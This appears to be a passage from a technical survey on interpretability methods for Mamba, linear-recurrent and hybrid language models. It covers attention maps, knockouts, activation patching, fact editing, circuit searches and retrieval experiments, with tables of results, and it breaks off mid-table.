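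### Convolutions and gates in language models

Short convolutions and output gates matter differently in language models than in these small tasks. When *CyFA* (2026) removed the short convolution from a recent linear model, average recall fell by 1.55 points, compared with 5.20 points when it removed the forget gate. *Raven* (2026), whose model writes each token to only part of its memory, found that convolutions brought marginal gains on some benchmarks and left them out. Output gates consistently improved the Raven model's retrieval, although Koren and colleagues could remove them without any loss.

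One possible reason is that a language model has many layers, so an earlier layer can supply the previous-token step, as it did for Mamba in Associative Treecall. The convolution would then be convenient for induction but not necessary.

Convolutions may also serve other purposes. *Test-Time Forecasting* (2026) criticises most theory of linear attention for ignoring them. It proves that repeatedly applying a block with a two-token convolution before a linear attention layer can reproduce gradient descent for predicting how a system changes from one step to the next. As in induction, the layer has to pair each item with the next one.

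### Serial recall in pretrained models

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) looked for induction-like behaviour in pretrained models, including Mamba with 130 million parameters, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B. Each prompt repeated one anchor token, followed each time by different random tokens, and ended with the anchor. All the models assigned a higher probability to the tokens that had directly followed the anchor than to the other random tokens.

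This resembles the task with several values per key. A linear layer without decay would weight all the successors equally, and decay alone would favour the latest. Falcon-Mamba instead favoured successors near the beginning of the prompt, so neither mechanism is enough to explain its behaviour.

Bajaj and colleagues then ranked channels by multiplying each channel's activation by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability. They removed the highest-ranked channels and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen ones. The table shows how much the average probability of the successors fell, where a negative number means it rose.

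| Model | Which channels | Fall with 1% removed | Fall with 5% removed | Fall with 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Highest-ranked | 67.8% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Mamba | Random | −91.7% | 6.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Highest-ranked | 11.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Random | 35.7% | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma | Highest-ranked | −17.2% | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| RecurrentGemma | Random | 9.6% | 43.2% | 58.9% |

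At 5% and 10%, the highest-ranked channels mattered more in every model. At 1% the results are erratic, and removing random channels from Mamba nearly doubled the signal. The probabilities are also small, a few ten-thousandths for Mamba in these prompts.

I would not treat the selected channels as an induction circuit on this evidence. The ranking favours any channel that strongly affects the correct token's probability, so removing the top channels should lower that probability whatever they do. Bajaj and colleagues caution that the channels are not one-to-one equivalents of induction heads. The experiment also can't show which part of a channel was responsible for the recall, because setting the channel's output to zero removes the effects of its convolution, state and gate together.

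## Attention maps, knockouts and circuit searches applied to Mamba

The effective attention matrix splits a layer's output into contributions from each input position. It therefore shows which tokens a channel reads, whereas removing the whole channel can show only that it matters. Researchers have used the matrix to draw attention maps of trained Mamba models and to cut the link between two chosen tokens. Activation patching, fact editing, probes and steering don't need the matrix, only activations or weights that can be recorded and changed, and Mamba has a residual stream just as a transformer does.

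### One matrix per channel

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, computed the effective attention matrix M for each channel of trained models that use the original Mamba. For a given text, the matrix is exact, since multiplying it by the channel's inputs returns the output of the state-space step. But it covers only that step, leaving out the convolution and activation function before it and the output gate after it. It also treats B, C and the decays as fixed, although the layer computes them from the text. An entry therefore measures how much of the current output came from position j, but does not predict how the output would change with a different token there.

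The number of attention matrices in Mamba is a practical problem. Ali and colleagues compare two tiny image classifiers, a vision Mamba with 384 channels per layer and a transformer with 3 heads per layer. With one matrix per channel or head, the Mamba has 128 times as many. They get "three orders of magnitude" by also counting the 16 parts of each channel's matrix, one per state coordinate, which raises the ratio to 2,048.

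Averaging the matrices over all channels gives a readable map, but positive and negative weights can cancel. Attention rollout, a method from transformer research, adds an identity matrix to each layer's averaged matrix to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the results across all layers. A second method, attribution, weights the averaged matrix by gradients for the predicted class and keeps only the positive part.

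### Adding the convolution and the gate

Later the same year, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to most of the block. The convolution is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so it is already a matrix. The gate multiplies each position's output by a number, which makes it a diagonal matrix. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, which one can record and treat as another diagonal factor. For each channel, the result is

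H = (gate) × M × (recorded sigmoids) × (convolution)

Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal factor for the normalisation after the gate. Multiplying the channel's input by H gives exactly the channel's output, apart from bias terms, which Zimerman and colleagues leave out. They give similar matrices for RWKV and for Griffin, the design behind RecurrentGemma, though the RWKV version ignores the token shift on the values.

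Despite this exactness, H does not show how the output would respond to a changed token, because the change would also alter the gates, sigmoids, keys and decays that H holds fixed. Similarly, one can write z² as z times z and treat the first factor as a fixed weight. At z = 3 that weight is 3, but a small increase in z raises z² by about six times as much.

Both papers tested whether the maps are useful by masking image pixels in order of relevance and measuring the model's accuracy as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent.

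| Masked first | Method | M alone | H | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant (lower is better) | Raw weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Most relevant | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Most relevant | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant (higher is better) | Raw weights | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Least relevant | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Least relevant | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

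H beats M in every row, and this comparison is fair because both columns describe the same Mamba model. The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence because, as Ali and colleagues point out, a model that handles blacked-out patches badly will score low in both tests, however good its maps are.

The papers also compared the maps with human outlines of the objects in the images. With attribution, M classified 74.7% of pixels correctly, H 79.6% and the transformer 79.3%. Zimerman and colleagues then left parts out of H:

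| Matrix | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.6% |
| Without the activation function | 79.3% |
| Without the gate | 75.1% |
| Without the convolution | 70.0% |
| State-space step only | 72.4% |

The convolution contributes most, and including the gate without the convolution is worse than using the state-space step alone. Some of the convolution's benefit may come from smoothing, which Zimerman and colleagues noticed in their pictures of the matrices. A smoother map can fit an object's outline better without showing more accurately what the model used.

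For text, they report that H improved both masking scores. However, the table's caption lists the opposite direction as better, so the image results are safer to rely on. They also tried AMPLIFY, which uses attributions from a proxy model to add hints to the examples in a prompt. On sarcasm detection, a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 44.5% without hints, 53.1% with hints from M and 56.2% with hints from H. Across six such comparisons, H was 1.2 percentage points better than M on average.

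### Measuring contributions instead of weights

A large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is close to zero or if W_O discards that value. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) therefore computes the vector that token j adds to the residual stream at position t, across all channels and after W_O, and reduces it to one number, such as its length. This gives one map per layer instead of more than a thousand, and channels cancel only where their effects on the residual stream cancel.

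Their method holds the gate and the normalisation at their recorded values, as H does, but applies the Swish activation to each token's share of the convolution separately, so the results need not add up to what the layer computes. In the earlier example with contributions of 2 and −2, the total was 1.52 instead of 0. Holding the sigmoid at its recorded value, as Zimerman and colleagues do, would assign the two tokens 1 and −1, which add up to the correct total.

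In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, Pitorro and Treviso's measure of this error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. They removed the error by continuing the model's training without the Swish activation function. The retrained model translated German into English about as well as a model that had the same extra training but kept Swish, scoring 83.3 against 83.6 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Dao and Gu had also found that Mamba-2 could do without this function.

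Pitorro and Treviso tested their maps on tasks where the relevant tokens are known in advance. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the map should show a diagonal line linking the copied tokens to their sources. The test accepted the three main diagonals, which allows for a shift of one position. Compared with the maps of Ali and colleagues, their best version raised average precision, which is 1 if all the expected entries rank first, from 0.36 to 0.47 for Mamba and from 0.49 to 0.86 for Mamba-2. In translation, they compared the maps with human word alignments. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the alignment error fell from 0.84 to 0.46.

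Each translation score comes from the layer where that method did best, so someone without reference alignments would not know which layer to use. Methods that combine all layers avoid this choice, but the combined version of LATIM had an error of 0.68 on the same test, compared with 0.50 for MambaLRP, which passes relevance scores backward through the model. The copying and translation tests also rely on the assumption that the model uses the tokens a person would expect, without checking it by intervening.

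The maps can still suggest why a model fails. When a prompt contained several keys with numbers attached, the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 did not consistently concentrate on the requested key, and in one example it returned the wrong number. On a task that involves finding the most frequent words in a passage, the contributions of repeated words shrank with distance, which may be why the models miscounted. Pitorro and Treviso suggest extending the method to DeltaNet, but this would first require choosing between two exact ways of unrolling the layer.

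### Cutting one link in a shared state

An attention map describes a model's computation without changing it. Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, sets chosen attention weights to zero and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. This is simple in a softmax head because every pair of positions has its own weight. A recurrent layer has no such weight to delete, because token j writes to a state that all later tokens read. Removing that write therefore removes j's contribution for all of them.

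*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* works within this limitation by blocking a token from every later position at once. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, instead set single entries M_tj to zero, which is equivalent to subtracting token j's contribution from the output at position t without changing the state that other positions read.

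In the three-token example with decay, the outputs were 2, 6 and 1.8, and token 1 supplied 0.8 of the last one. Cutting the link from token 1 to token 3 lowers the third output to 1 and leaves the second at 6. Deleting token 1's write lowers the third output to 1 and the second to 5.

In the same example, a knockout misses token 2's effect on the third output. Token 2 has a weight of zero at token 3, so cutting that link changes nothing. But token 2 also applied a decay of 0.5 to the state, and if the layer had skipped token 2, the third output would have been 2.6 instead of 1.8. A token can therefore reduce what later tokens retrieve even when no entry of M can be cut to remove that effect.

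The convolution also carries part of token j into the state through the writes at j+1 to j+3, and setting M_tj to zero leaves those writes intact. When researchers cut the links from a phrase of several tokens, most of these writes occur at positions within the phrase and are cut too, but some information from the last token can still get through at the positions that follow. Endy and colleagues argue from their results that setting M_tj to zero works well enough, since it reproduces effects known from transformers. This supports the method but doesn't show that the cuts are complete.

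### Factual recall with links removed

Endy and colleagues used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all their models completed correctly. They cut links into the final token, where the model makes its prediction, nine consecutive layers at a time. These links came from the subject ("Beats Music"), the words expressing the relation, the first token, and the final token itself.

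Cutting the links from the subject in late-intermediate layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer in Mamba and Mamba-2 at three sizes each, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and in GPT-2, an older transformer. The drop was largest in the smallest models, perhaps because cutting the links in nine layers affects 37.5% of their depth.

The other sources separated the architectures:

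| Links cut from | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words | Matter most in early layers | Matter in later layers | Matter in later layers |
| First token | Matters | No comparable dependence | No comparable dependence |
| Final token to itself | No surge reported | Late cuts first lower, then sharply raise, the correct answer's probability | No surge reported |

Two newer transformers, Llama 3 and Mistral, followed a pattern like GPT-2's. The first-token effect fits the earlier explanation of attention sinks.

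In the original Mamba, cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Falcon-Mamba also showed a marked increase. Endy and colleagues found this surprising and left it to future work. The cut may simply raise the probability of whichever answer the model already ranked first. The model already answered every prompt in the set correctly, so the experiment can't distinguish that effect from better recall. Until someone explains the increase, a rise or fall in probability after a late cut in these models is hard to interpret as information gained or lost.

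A further experiment used a feature of the state-space layer that softmax heads lack. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels by their learned decay constants and cut the links from the subject only in the slowest third or only in the fastest third. Cutting the slow channels had about the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast ones did almost nothing. This is what one would expect if facts travel across several tokens, but it confirms that a constant readable from the weights predicts which channels carry them. (The sorting ignores the step size, which also affects how fast a channel forgets in a particular text.)

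### Patching and editing through the residual stream

Activation patching is the restoration procedure that Arora and colleagues used on their two-layer models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applied it to pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan, where the correct sport is basketball, and the same sentence about Pelé, and restored an activation from the first prompt in a run on the second. If p is the probability of "basketball", the indirect effect of that activation is

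(p after patching − p for Pelé) / (p for Jordan − p for Pelé)

A value of 1 means that the patch restores the original answer completely. This procedure does not depend on whether the layer is a form of attention.

On average over 400 facts, the residual stream of the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba had large effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. The switch came at about layer 46 and was sharper than in Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Earlier work had found large effects in the same two places in GPT models. The state-space step's output mattered only at the last token of the prompt in later layers, as attention output does in transformers.

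Mamba seems to differ from transformers in which components retrieve the fact. In transformers, the output of the MLP layers matters at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, which suggested that these layers retrieve the fact. Mamba has no MLP layers, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* found no component with a strong effect at the subject alone. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. Blocking the path through the state-space step, the gate or the whole block reduced the effect at the subject in each case, so retrieval seems to be spread over the block.

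Editing still worked. ROME, a method developed for transformers, treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys to values and adds a rank-one matrix to it, so that one key returns a new value. The paper applied it to 2,000 false facts, testing whether the edit changed the answer, survived rephrasing and left related facts alone. Edits succeeded over a range of early and middle layers in any of three matrices: the one that feeds the convolution, the one that computes the gate, and W_O. In early layers, edits to the first matrix generalised poorly to rephrasings, and edits to the other two became less effective after about layer 43. According to the project's web page, editing W_O worked best overall. Since edits worked in three different matrices, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited matrix.

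*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites work from the same year in which Paulo, Marshall and Belrose transferred three other methods of this kind to Mamba. Contrastive activation addition steers a model by adding the average difference between its activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer to show what the model would predict at that depth. The third method trains probes to detect what a model represents as true even when its output differs. In later steering work, Sunku Mohan and colleagues used effective attention matrices to weight activations, but the intervention was a multiplication that could be applied to any network.

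### Indirect objects and layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit rather than only locating important activations. In their task, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should predict "Lucas", the name that occurs only once. The 48-layer, 370-million-parameter Mamba is correct about 96% of the time.

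They first replaced each layer's input, at one position at a time, with its value from a prompt in which a changed name leads to a different answer. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. To find out which layers move information between tokens, they fed every layer's convolution inputs from the altered prompt, then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, choosing the layer that helped most at each step, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set of restored layers, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

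Layer 39's state appeared to retain what the layer wrote one position after each name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's terms separately and found that the convolution was responsible. The term that mattered was the one that reads the previous token, at the position after the name. They did not know why the model shifts the names. Arora and colleagues later found a similar delay in most of their small Mamba models, so the shift is probably not specific to this task.

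The patching also showed that the convolution's weight for the token three positions back was always zero in the trained model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. This narrows the convolution's window from four tokens to three, which would leave nine query-key circuits per layer instead of sixteen if one ignores the activation function.

If Mamba stores the subject of a factual prompt with the same shift, cutting links only from the subject's own positions would miss the write that contains the subject's last token. Endy and colleagues' knockouts may therefore underestimate how much the subject matters, and by a different amount in Mamba than in a transformer.

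To test how layer 39 represents names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged its state-space input one position after each name, using 50 to 100 examples per name and position. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another switched the model's preference to the intended name more than 95% of the time. This supports the claim that names correspond to directions that one can add and subtract. The experiment doesn't show how the layer uses these directions, because the original Mamba computes keys, values, queries and step sizes from this input, so the swap changes all of them.

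Averages from the three names in the first sentence were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the two names in the second sentence. The model must therefore mark a name as repeated. The convolution in layer 39 can't do this, because the third and fifth names both follow another name and the word "and", so some earlier layer has to carry information between the sentences.

Edge attribution patching gave further evidence that layer 39's output mattered only at the last token of the prompt. The method treats the embedding, the 48 layers and the final output as nodes, with an edge from each to every later one, which makes 1,225 edges. It estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input, which avoids a separate run for every edge. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept these estimates separate for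 each token position and searched for the smallest set of edges that preserved 85% accuracy. Removing every edge out of layer 39 except those at the last token then lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

The resulting graph is still far from a readable algorithm. Almost every layer before layer 41 receives at least some of the names directly from the embedding, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe the circuit as only partly reverse-engineered. They looked for the step size adding and removing information but did not find the results insightful. The matching rule by which the layer selects the one name that isn't repeated is still missing. They did not attempt a query-key analysis, which would be the natural way to look for it. Other layers are also worth examining despite the importance of layer 39, as the two different sets of heads for Mamba's state sinks showed.

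### Transcoders on a four-layer model

A researcher's 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, combines the residual stream with the effective attention matrix. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to imitate part of a model while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. Researchers hope each unit, or feature, will have a recognisable meaning. In transformers, transcoders usually imitate the MLP layers, but Mamba has none, so the researcher trains one transcoder for each entire block.

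In the post's formulas, the transcoder receives the residual stream at a single position, but the block's output also depends on the state. The transcoder can therefore learn the block's usual output for a given input, but not what the state brings in from earlier tokens in a particular text. The author calls this a minor issue because most movement between tokens happens before the last layer.

The post uses M to trace information between tokens. The contribution of channel h at token s to a later feature is the product of the channel's M_ts entry, its input at s, and the feature's weight on that channel. The convolution and the gate are each represented by the ratio of the activation after that step to the activation before it. The author calls this a "brute approximation". A ratio at one position can't represent information that the convolution brings in from the previous position, as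 it did in layer 39 of the larger model. The written formula also leaves out the projections into and out of the block, although the code may include them.

The example comes from a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model favours words such as "excited". If a sentence about eating toast comes first, it favours "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes active. Artificially activating this feature made "hungry" the top prediction even without the toast sentence. It also made stories that began with "Once upon a time" turn to food and cooking. The tracing procedure linked the feature to the word "eat" through channel 920 in layer 0.

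The interventions are good evidence that the feature promotes words about food. They don't test the route that the tracing procedure found, because directly activating the feature bypasses that route. The post does not report a direct test, such as cutting the link from "eat" in channel 920 with the method Endy and colleagues used.

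## Recurrent layers in models that also use softmax attention

The transformer analysis applies directly to the softmax layers of a hybrid model, but the W_Q and W_K in those layers read a residual stream that earlier recurrent layers have written to. A recurrent layer can therefore change a softmax head's queries, keys or values, and a researcher can test each of these effects without unrolling the recurrence.

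### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how models answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The model must output the letter of the right option, so it has to find that letter in the prompt as well as know the answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, two heads are mainly responsible for this. A gather head collects the text of each option at the option's last token, a line break. An aggregate head in the next layer attends from the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the line break after the correct option. Bick and colleagues cut the model to its first 18 layers and kept only these two heads in the last two of those layers. The model still scored 66%, but without either head its score fell to the level of guessing.

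They repeated the test on two recurrent models. Llamba-8B consists of Mamba-2 layers trained to imitate Llama's, and Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba, whose units are channels.

| Model | Units kept (gather + aggregate) | Accuracy | Without gather | Without aggregate | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
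| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Bick and colleagues then restricted the remaining units' effective attention so that gather heads could read only within an option and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. Accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that gathering and aggregating are enough. Llamba may have inherited this arrangement from its teacher, Llama, but Falcon-Mamba had no such teacher. The recurrent models depend less on having both parts, since removing one leaves their accuracy well above 25%.

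Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba models complete associative recall within one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute their different result to their use of large pretrained models and natural benchmarks. The length of the gathered text may also matter, because an answer option is often longer than Mamba's four-token convolution window.

### Why the recurrent versions are less sharp

In the recurrent models, gather heads leak across the boundaries between options, and aggregate heads also put weight on the tokens around the correct line break. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which blurs boundaries. The formulas for a Mamba-2 head suggest two more specific reasons. Increasing the query's norm does not concentrate the weights on fewer tokens, and the weights on two neighbouring tokens differ by only one decay factor, which separates them only if the later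 token erases much of the state.

The recurrent models seem to compensate by using more heads. When Bick and colleagues disabled the 20 heads that mattered most for looking up values in a dictionary, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 68.1% to 38.1%, while Llamba's fell only from 60.7% to 59.0%. But a smaller Llamba, with 3 billion parameters, lost 10 points when they disabled 10 heads.

In another experiment, they trained a Mamba-2 replacement for each Llama layer separately and combined the replacements into one model. It scored 64% on tests of knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Putting Llama's original layers back one at a time mostly changed nothing or made things worse, except at layer 17. Restoring just one of Llama's 1,024 heads, an aggregate head in that layer, raised the MMLU score to 44%. Restoring a second aggregate head from the same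 layer raised it to 50%, which closed half the gap with Llama.

In hybrid models trained from scratch, the softmax layers appear to perform the aggregating step. Bick and colleagues disabled the reads of nine softmax heads at the last position in Zamba2-7B and left every recurrent layer intact. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used this finding to build hybrids. They ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by importance for dictionary lookup, kept the highest-ranked and replaced the others with recurrent heads. The table gives the average score on five retrieval-heavy tests as a share of the original model's.

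| Softmax heads kept | State size | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 64 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 64 | 95.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 90.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 81.0% |

Ten softmax heads provide most of the capability that 512 did, and the recurrent state can then shrink to an eighth of its size with a moderate loss in performance. The recurrent heads also contribute to retrieval. Dictionary lookup accuracy fell from 99.3% to 72.6% with the smallest state, and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads were individually important for this task.

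Michalak and Abreu (2025) make a stronger claim in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, concluding that retrieval depends "exclusively" on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. When they disabled all softmax heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, the models could no longer find a fact hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. This shows that attention is necessary for retrieval in these models. But showing that the recurrent layers are unnecessary would require intervening on those layers.

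### Removing a block and transplanting its output

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, and Granite-4.0-H, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight key-value pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, followed by a question about one key and the start of an answer, so that the next token should be that key's value. They wrote 100 prompts in this main format. One of the two other formats presents the dictionary as a bulleted list, and the other puts each value before its key.

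To find where the lookup happens, they removed layers from the end of the 32-layer, 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Retrieval was at chance unless they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. They then treated each run of recurrent layers between two softmax layers as a block, which gives the 9B model eight blocks of three layers each.

Removal sets the outputs of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every position but keeps its MLP layers. Transplanting is activation patching between two prompts that have the same dictionary but different questions. It replaces the outputs of the block's recurrent layers at the last position of one prompt with those from the other. The transplant succeeds if the model then returns the value that answers the other prompt's question.

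| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block just before the reader | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The two interventions identify different blocks. Zeng and colleagues call the first one the Encode block and the one before the reader the Address block. These two blocks and the reader form their Encode–Address circuit. Transplanting the Address block's output redirected 97% to 99% of answers across the three formats, while transplanting any other block's output redirected none.

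Removing the Address block also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The model still answered every question in the main format correctly, although its reader had almost stopped attending to the right entry. The difference between the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of the correct value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, recovered the answer from this weaker signal. In models with less redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in the 1-billion-parameter Granite.

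The Encode block has a simpler role. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a single linear map applied to each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00, so this first block doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task. It does more on ordinary text, where the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

### The query from one run and the keys from another

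Removing the Address block changes the residual stream both at the last position, where the reader forms its query, and at the dictionary entries, which supply its keys. To separate the two effects, Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block, then recomputed the reader's attention with the query from one run and the keys from the other.

Selectivity was measured as the logarithm of the attention weight on the correct entry minus the average logarithm of the weights on the other entries. The softmax denominator cancels, so selectivity compares query-key scores almost directly. The last column gives selectivity as a ratio of attention weights.

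| Query from | Keys from | Selectivity | Right entry's attention relative to a typical other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | Intact run | 5.45 | 233 |
| Run without the block | Intact run | 1.36 | 4 |
| Intact run | Run without the block | 4.80 | 122 |

The reader ranked the right entry first in only about half of the prompts with the damaged query, but in all of them with the damaged keys. Damaging the keys still reduced the ratio by about half, so the block contributes to both, but mainly to the query.

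This is Q-composition, in the terms of the transformer analysis, with a recurrent layer in the place of the earlier head. If r_t is the vector that a recurrent layer has read from its state and gated, and W_O' is the matrix with which it writes to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the reader's score for position j is

(W_O' r_t)^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

apart from rotary positions and the rescaling before the read. Everything between r_t and x_j is a fixed matrix that one can compute from the weights. Decay, delta-rule writes and gates complicate how the layer arrives at r_t, but they do not affect this part of the product.

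The requested key reaches the Address block through the block's state. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the Address block's three layers from the first run to the second, and then let the model process the second prompt's last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of the first block, or of the block just before the Address block, redirected none. Changing the Address block's input at the last position while keeping its state also redirected none.

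### Exchanging blocks between models

Zeng and colleagues exchanged Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, which have different update rules and were trained separately. They used linear maps to translate between the two residual streams and left both models' weights unchanged. In the table, the control is the better of two substitutes: a linear map in place of the whole block, or the donor block with its recurrent outputs set to zero.

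| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Best control | Donor's block inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B → Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 1B → Qwen 0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B → Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B → Qwen 9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A flexible enough translation could solve the task by itself, but the controls showed that it did not do so here. The successful exchanges suggest that a delta-rule block and a Mamba-2 block can serve the same function for the component that reads their output, although their states work differently.

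The last row shows a much weaker result. Zeng and colleagues evaluated Qwen 9B after layer 19, where the intact model scores 0.75, to keep later readers from compensating for the removed blocks. The transplanted blocks recovered only 0.11 of the 0.40 lost by removal. Granite 7B has a softmax layer between the two Address blocks it uses, and the experiment inserted the blocks without that layer. Exchanging only the outputs in the same direction, from Granite to Qwen, worked better and redirected 83% of answers. Qwen 9B can evidently use much of the output of Granite's blocks, even though those blocks cannot compute it well inside Qwen.

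### More blocks in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant experiments in six Qwen3.5 models. The figures for the 0.8B and 9B models match averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
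| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block steers three readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader does not influence the later ones and different blocks steer different readers, so no single block can redirect the answer.

The last model breaks the pattern in the removal column, which might otherwise suggest growing redundancy. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether to compare it by total or active size. Zeng and colleagues leave this open.

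### A key that the model has to work out

In the dictionary prompts, the requested key appears in the question and again just before the answer ("The value of mango is"), so the Address block only has to carry the key a short distance. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions whose key the model must first compute. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must look up Alice to answer "Where is the ball?", even though the question doesn't name her.

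They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another, choosing the stories so that three explanations predict different answers. If the copied vector holds the answer, the model should favour the office, where the first story puts Alice. If it holds the key, the model should favour the garden, where the second story puts her. If it holds only the position of the relevant fact, the model should favour whatever place the second story gives at that position.

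The explanation based on a key fitted best just before the layer that turns the key into an answer, and that layer contained attention in all twelve models. Nemotron-H, a hybrid, has 28 layers that move information between tokens, and the four that use softmax attention accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer's score. Replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers with their outputs from a story about Bob shifted part of the lookup from Alice to Bob.

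The swap's effect is only partly specific to the selected layers. In Nemotron-H, recurrent layers chosen as controls created almost as much of the lookup for Bob as the selected layers did, but they left the lookup for Alice nearly intact, while the selected layers reduced it.

Kale and colleagues also found a small exception to the rule that only softmax layers retrieve information in hybrids. They changed a fact in the states of the recurrent layers after the last softmax layer, so no softmax layer could retrieve it. This raised the odds of the new fact's answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. The effect disappeared when the task used numbers instead of words.

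### Facts from the cache, language from the state

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support that claim. In its split-prefill experiment, a model reads a context, then keeps only its key-value cache or only its recurrent state (including the short convolution's recent inputs) before reading the question. The experiment tests four abilities: looking up a value, naming the element at a given place in a list, obeying an instruction to answer in a certain language, and keeping up a persona such as a pirate.

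| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
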